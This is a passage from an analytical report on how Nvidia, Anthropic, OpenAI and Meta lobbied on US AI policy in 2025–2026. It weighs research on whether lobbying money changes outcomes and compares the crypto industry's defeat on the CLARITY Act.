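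On 19 November Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor, which would let states pass stricter laws. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte has not agreed to her changes and that she may go ahead without him. Her party will control both chambers from January, which makes a floor more likely than it was in the summer. Companies could then face much the same patchwork of state laws that they wanted Congress to remove.

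The best argument for a ceiling is that conflicting rules are hard to follow, especially for small companies. The trade association's president, Matt Schruers, cited laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data needed for them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects that a freeze would keep states from responding to new dangers. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection is strongest if Congress blocks state rules without adopting comparable federal ones, as the 2025 moratorium would have done.

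Anthropic opposed that moratorium and OpenAI supported it, but both want federal rules that override at least some state laws. Bloomberg Government reported in December 2025 that major AI companies favoured a federal standard, but did not attribute that position to Nvidia or Meta by name.

### The companies' positions compared

The table lists a position only where a company's public statements support it. A dash does not mean that the company is neutral.

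| Issue | Nvidia | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Against broad controls, but accepts the November rule on remote access | For tighter controls | – | – |
| Preemption of state AI laws | – | For one federal standard, but against the 2025 moratorium | For, including the 2025 moratorium | – |
| Mandatory safety rules | – | For | For | – |
| Antitrust protection | – | For a narrow waiver to discuss the pace of development | Lobbied on protection for sharing information, but says safety talks need no waiver | – |

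Meta's column is empty even though it spent the most. Its public support for age checks by app stores doesn't show where it stands on these four issues. Meta and Nvidia both signed the September accord, which Zuckerberg called a starting point for industry-wide standards, but signing a voluntary pledge doesn't show whether either company would support a law that made the same promises compulsory.

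The clearest conflict is between Nvidia and Anthropic over chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved closer together on safety rules since 2025. On 30 November the leaders of both companies separately repeated their calls for tighter rules on advanced AI (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

On safety rules, Anthropic and OpenAI favour more oversight, so Steinhauser's complaint that all the money opposes regulation isn't literally true. The Project On Government Oversight, which quoted him, also noted that some companies favour more oversight, though it didn't name any. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $3.64 million of the $11.69 million that the four companies in the table spent in the third quarter, or 31 per cent. Anthropic alone accounted for 18 per cent.

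These percentages don't measure support for regulation, because some of the money went to other subjects, such as copyright, where OpenAI wants looser restrictions. Steinhauser was talking about campaign donations as well as lobbying. The main super PAC for lighter regulation planned a budget several times what Anthropic gave to the other side. "All" is an exaggeration, but his broader point about an imbalance may well be right.

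Support for regulation can also be selective. Democratic Representative Sam Liccardo said that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. But large developers already do some of these things voluntarily. A rule that delays one of their own profitable models would be a better test of Anthropic's and OpenAI's support. Anthropic's draft would allow such a delay only in extreme cases, while the FRONTIER Act, whose framework OpenAI has endorsed, goes further.

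Amba Kak told the Financial Times that the companies were lobbying as much for an "industrial policy that supports the industry" as against regulation, according to PYMNTS. Kak co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group, and advised the FTC under Biden. Industrial policy is government help for a chosen industry, such as subsidies, infrastructure or trade rules.

Good evidence supports her view. Bloomberg Government reported that technology executives and lobbyists at a White House meeting in December 2025 successfully pressed for measures that included more exports of AI chips and tools. OpenAI has lobbied on a bill to give researchers publicly supported computing power, and one of Anthropic's lobbying firms has worked on AI infrastructure and government procurement. Even the dispute over chips partly supports her view, since Nvidia and Anthropic each want trade rules that would help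 their own business.

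## Whether lobbying money changes policy

The largest study of lobbying in Washington, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), found only a weak link between money and success. It followed 98 policy issues for about four years each, starting between 1999 and 2002. Sixty per cent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

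Baumgartner's team drew organisations at random from lobbying reports, with those that filed more reports more likely to be chosen. Most lobbying research starts instead with famous fights, which are a poor guide to what usually happens. The team asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue that had crossed their desk. The answers ranged from huge issues, such as trade relations with China, to obscure ones, such as what Medicaid pays for social workers' services in nursing homes. Through more than 300 interviews, the researchers identified the main advocates on each issue, both people and groups, and sorted those who wanted the same outcome into "sides". They found 214 sides and 2,221 advocates, about 40 per cent of whom were government officials.

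The average company spent about $1 million on lobbying, more than five times as much as the average citizens' group, and had more than twice as much support from party leaders, the White House and other senior officials. But in *Does Money Buy Power?*, Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) found that money was fairly evenly split between the sides, partly because citizens' groups often joined forces with wealthy companies. The side with more lobbyists, larger budgets and more campaign donations won only half the time, according to the university magazine UNC Endeavors.

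Even a well-funded campaign with no organised opposition can fail. In 1999 telephone companies and almost 100 other groups lobbied to abolish a 3 per cent tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. The House passed their bill with only two votes against. The Senate had other priorities and ran out of time, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut was gone.

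Wealthy interests can still be powerful despite these results, because existing law already reflects their earlier victories and they often only need to prevent change. "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it," Baumgartner told Pacific Standard for the article *K Street and the Status Quo*. A piece published by the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, called changing policy 40 per cent of the time an "astonishing success rate" in a city where it is hard to get anything done.

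A few groups may also matter much more than the rest. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared about 1,800 proposed policy changes with the views of the public and of powerful interest groups, and found that the groups' positions helped predict which proposals became policy. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that this is compatible with Baumgartner's result, because the most established groups can influence policy even if the total money on each side cancels out.

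The study probably undercounts issues handled entirely by government agencies, which is its most important limit for AI companies. The researchers interviewed companies' government relations staff, who mostly deal with Congress, rather than the lawyers and engineers who work on regulations. The study was most likely to miss decisions like those on Nvidia's export licences and the June order against Anthropic's models.

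### What a dollar of lobbying returns

*Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) examined a 2004 law that let American companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of the usual 35 per cent. It found that companies that had lobbied for this tax holiday saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying.

That figure is valid only if the tax holiday would not have happened without the lobbying. It also comes from a campaign that succeeded, and an average that included failed campaigns for other tax breaks would be lower. More than 800 companies used the tax holiday, and many of them saved on taxes without having lobbied for it.

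*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) tries to take failed lobbying into account. Kang collected the energy proposals before Congress in 2007 and 2008, including those that were not enacted, along with the energy industry's lobbying on them. She modelled companies for and against a proposal as choosing how much to spend, knowing that their opponents are doing the same. She estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on a proposal's chance of becoming law, but that the average return was still over 130 per cent.

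Both results are possible because the stakes are so large. Suppose a company spends $1 million lobbying for a bill that would be worth $1 billion to it. If the spending raises the bill's chance of passing by 0.23 percentage points, the expected gain is $2.3 million, a 130 per cent return. Nobody watching Congress would notice such a small change in the odds, and the spending would usually make no difference to whether the bill passed.

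Kang's estimate is more useful than the 22,000 per cent figure for judging the AI companies' spending, because it accounts for failed lobbying and lobbying by opponents. But it depends on her model accurately describing how companies decide what to spend, and it covers only one industry in one Congress.

### What companies pay lobbyists for

Lobbyists can offer knowledge of a subject or access to people in power. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) tested the value of access by comparing former Senate aides' lobbying revenue before and after the senators they had worked for left office. When a senator leaves, the former aide loses a contact but still knows as much about tax or telecoms.

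Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost an average of 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasted for years, so it is hard to attribute to a gradual loss of interest or skill. A former aide who had been bringing in $400,000 a year would lose almost $100,000.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) tested whether lobbyists mainly sell connections or expertise in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* If they mainly sold expertise, a health specialist would keep working on health when a politician they were connected to moved from a health committee to a defence committee. The researchers found that lobbyists tended to follow the politician to the new subject. They also found some experts whom politicians of both parties listened to, so knowledge counts too. However, connections earned a more consistent premium.

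These studies measure what clients pay for but don't show what they get in return. Clients might overestimate the value of a former aide, though they would probably not keep paying for years if the access were worthless. The results also help explain the hiring at Nvidia and Anthropic. Two of Nvidia's outside lobbyists used to work for Senator Roger Wicker, who will lose the chair of the defence committee when Democrats take over in January. Their connection to him will probably be worth less then, and Anthropic's many former Democratic aides will become more useful.

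Access and information can also come together. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports an expert's account of a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. The hire may have helped, but Microsoft would have been an obvious guest anyway as one of the most important companies in AI.

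### Why it is hard to prove an effect

Companies lobby most when they are in trouble. Anthropic's spending rose by half in the quarter when the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon, but that does not mean the lobbying caused the ban. A simple comparison of spending and results can therefore make lobbying look useless or even harmful, just as comparing death rates inside and outside hospitals would make hospitals look dangerous.

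Timing can also make lobbying look more effective than it is. Lobbying in American states rises sharply while legislators are writing the budget, mostly because of business groups, according to de Figueiredo's *Budgets and the timing, intensity, and composition of interest group lobbying*. Nvidia's spending likewise peaked in both years while Congress was working on the defence bill. Because companies lobby when they expect a decision, policy often changes soon after such peaks, but it might have changed without them.

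Successful opposition to a bill often leaves little evidence. If a lobbyist persuades a committee aide that a proposal is unworkable, senators may never introduce it, and lobbying reports would not reveal this. The GAIN AI Act is unusual because senators had already put it into their defence bill, so its removal was public.

Rival lobbying also hides effects. If Nvidia and its opponents each shift a bill's chances by ten points in opposite directions, the chances stay the same and neither side seems to have had any influence. But either side would be worse off if it stopped. So the weak link that Baumgartner's team found doesn't show that a company could stop lobbying without harming its interests.

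It is also hard to tell whether lobbyists changed an official's mind or helped one who already agreed with them. Baumgartner and colleagues found that lobbyists mostly do the latter, supplying research, publicity and lists of undecided members of Congress. The White House lobbied against the GAIN AI Act in 2025, as Nvidia wanted. Jensen Huang may have changed Trump's mind, or Trump may already have wanted to sell more American chips.

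### Why companies spend so little

If lobbying returned $220 on the dollar, companies should spend far more on it. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle about political spending in 1972. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) revisited it in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, noting that defence companies gave around $10 million in the 2000 election cycle, while the government bought more than $100 billion of equipment and services from such companies each year.

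AI companies are an extreme example of how little companies spend on lobbying relative to their revenue. Anthropic spent $2.11 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 for every $8,000 of its $17 billion in revenue.

| Company | Lobbying, July–September 2026 | Revenue in the same months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | $10 billion | 0.015% |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | $17 billion | 0.012% |
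| Nvidia | $2.15 million | about $109 billion | 0.002% |

Nvidia's revenue for July to September has to be estimated because its financial quarters end in late July and late October. It took in $96.2 billion in the quarter ending in July and $115 billion in the quarter ending in October. Adding one-third of the first figure to two-thirds of the second gives about $109 billion. Using either quarter's revenue on its own would still give about 0.002 per cent.

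Kang's results offer one solution to the puzzle. If lobbying rarely changes the outcome, the return on it is good but not enormous, and it probably falls as a company spends more. For example, a senator's aide who has already met Nvidia's lobbyists three times in a month would learn little from a fourth meeting.

Companies can also benefit from one another's lobbying. If Nvidia defeated export limits, AMD could sell more chips in China whether or not it had helped pay for the lobbying. This gives each company a reason to spend less, but the reason is weaker for Nvidia, which has most of the market and would keep most of the gains.

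Companies can also put money into elections. In February, Anthropic put in nearly ten times what it spent on lobbying in the third quarter. *Conflating Lobbying and PACs* (2025) found little overlap between organisations' lobbying and their campaign spending, so neither is a reliable proxy for the other. Heavy spending can also backfire. At a December hearing, Senator Jim Banks used Nvidia's lobbying spending against Huang.

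Policy can matter a lot to these companies even if their lobbying budgets are small. Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day at its third-quarter rate. If another government order stopped a tenth of its sales, it would lose about $18.5 million a day, more than three times what it spent on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Lobbying that shortened such an order by a day would more than pay for itself.

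### Regulatory capture

Lobbying can change a policy without making it worse, for example when a company corrects a technical mistake in a bill. Wei and colleagues reserve the term "regulatory capture" for cases in which industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest.

In January and February 2024, Wei's team interviewed 17 AI policy experts or small groups of experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers asked which methods of influence mattered most in American AI policy.

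| Method | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: meetings, dinners, briefings and other direct contact | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selectively sharing information | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Much of this would never appear in a lobbying report. If companies persuade Congress that strict rules would let China win the AI race, they help decide which bills members consider, even before a lobbyist asks for a vote. Companies also know far more about their models than officials do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this gap, together with rapid innovation and the concentration of resources in a few companies, makes AI especially prone to capture.

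Most of Wei's interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured. Their main fear was that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which is what David Sacks accused Anthropic of doing. One interviewee dismissed this danger on the grounds that AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they weren't trying to protect them with regulation. That argument is out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI now have billions of dollars in quarterly revenue to protect.

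The study is a good guide to what experts worried about in early 2024, but it can't show how well any of the methods worked. The number of interviews that mentioned a method doesn't measure how effective it was. AI Accountability Lab's 2026 study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, has the same limitation. It sorts the industry's methods into categories and proposes binding rules on meetings between companies and officials. A list of methods is useful for writing such rules, but not for estimating how often companies get their way.

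*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one possible route to regulatory capture, the written comments that anyone can send to a federal agency considering a rule. Companies might use these to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the industry can interpret. Filing a comment doesn't count as lobbying under the LDA, so the companies' reported totals don't include this work.

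Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against comments they had labelled by hand. After adjusting for comment length, they found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and law. The researchers therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to regulatory capture.

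That is reassuring about comments but provides little evidence about capture as a whole, because the study measured what people sent to agencies, not whether the agencies changed their plans. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review is mixed on whether comments change rules. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment only to explain why they are rejecting it, which helps them defend the rule in court.

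### What the AI companies got

The companies' record on their main issues is mixed.

| Company | Aim | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Keep new chip limits out of the defence bill | Succeeded in 2025, close to failing in 2026 |
| Nvidia | Sell better chips to China | Trump allowed the H200, but Nvidia no longer sells it there |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | Close to success |
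| Anthropic | Action against distillation by Chinese companies | No new law |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Binding federal safety rules | No law, only a voluntary accord |
| OpenAI | Federal rules that override state AI laws | No law |
| OpenAI | Antitrust protection for sharing safety information | Reportedly added to the defence bill, which has not yet passed |
| OpenAI | Freer use of copyrighted training data | No new law, and the courts are still divided |

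Congress has not acted on most of these issues, and it usually did not act on the 98 issues in Baumgartner's study either. The companies may still have influenced the drafts. Inaction on copyright may even suit OpenAI, because it is much better for the company than a law requiring a licence for all training data.

Chip exports are the best test of whether lobbying money decides policy, because Nvidia lobbied on them in two consecutive years. Nvidia spent 13 per cent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but was in a much worse position by December. It also spent about as much as Anthropic, which wanted the opposite outcome. Neither comparison fits the idea that the bigger spender wins.

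Nvidia's support inside the government changed far more than its lobbying budget did. The White House, which had sided with Nvidia in 2025, backed some of the new chip provisions in 2026, and the Megaspeed investigation made the company harder to defend. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' emphasis on allies in government. But it doesn't prove that Nvidia's 2026 lobbying had no effect, since nobody knows what the bills would look like if the company hadn't lobbied.

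Anthropic's lobbying does not deserve much credit for the stricter chip bills either. Its task was easier because many members of Congress already wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and smuggling gave them another reason to do so.

### The crypto industry and the CLARITY Act

The cryptocurrency industry has spent far more on politics than the AI companies have on lobbying, and it still lost its most important vote of 2026, on the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act). The bill would have given the industry its first full set of federal rules and divided oversight between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), with the CFTC getting most of the power. Critics believed the industry preferred the CFTC because it would be a weaker regulator, which crypto executives denied.

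The House passed the crypto bill by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, and the Senate Banking Committee approved it by 15 to 9 in May 2026. On 15 September it got 49 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the full Senate, with 50 against, according to *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), an NPR report carried by WYSO. Four Republicans voted no, including Thom Tillis, who also took a procedural step that allows the Senate to reconsider the bill.

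The crypto industry had spent more than $300 million on the 2024 and 2026 elections and had about $130 million left, according to CNA's *Crypto bill's defeat shows limits of industry's political machine* (2026). CoinGape's *Coinbase Cuts Q3 Lobbying After CLARITY Act Senate Defeat* (2026), citing Bloomberg Government data, reports that Coinbase and the main industry groups spent over $4 million on lobbying in each of the six quarters up to September. That quarterly lobbying total was less than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent together in the third quarter, so crypto differs from AI mainly in its election spending.

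Two problems that lobbying money could not easily fix helped defeat the bill. Trump reported in June that he had earned more than $1.4 billion from his family's crypto ventures, and Democrats demanded tougher limits on officials who profit from crypto. The White House accepted some restrictions, but the Justice Department would have enforced them, and Democrats did not trust it to act against a sitting president.

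Banks were the other obstacle. The bill would have allowed crypto companies to pay customers interest-like rewards on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Community bankers feared that customers would move their deposits, leaving less money to lend to local farms and businesses. They had thousands of members across the country to make that case to their own senators. They also had the small-town image this time, whereas banks had lost to credit unions in one of the cases that Leech and colleagues studied because the credit unions had a better one.

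But the same industry had won in 2025, when Congress passed the GENIUS Act on stablecoins with support from both parties. According to CNA, the industry's spending on the 2024 elections helped produce the Congress that passed the law. Money may therefore have helped the industry get a friendly hearing without guaranteeing the result. The Cato Institute, a think tank, summarised Baumgartner's findings in a similar way, saying that money secures "a place in the Washington game" but not victory.

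Election timing probably mattered as well. Democrats expected to gain seats in November, and the analyst Ian Katz thought they had become less afraid of the crypto industry's campaign money. In some Democratic primaries, candidates had successfully attacked opponents for ties to the industry. AI companies could face the same problem, since Democrats won the midterms partly by campaigning against the AI industry.

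Two House Democrats said on 1 December that they saw a way to revive the CLARITY Act in 2027 with stronger ethics rules and investor protections, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026). The SEC and CFTC are also writing their own rules, and Senator-elect Andy Barr wants them to use the failed bill as a "blueprint", MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026) reports. These rules could give the crypto industry much of what it wanted without another Senate vote, though a future administration could undo them more easily than a law.
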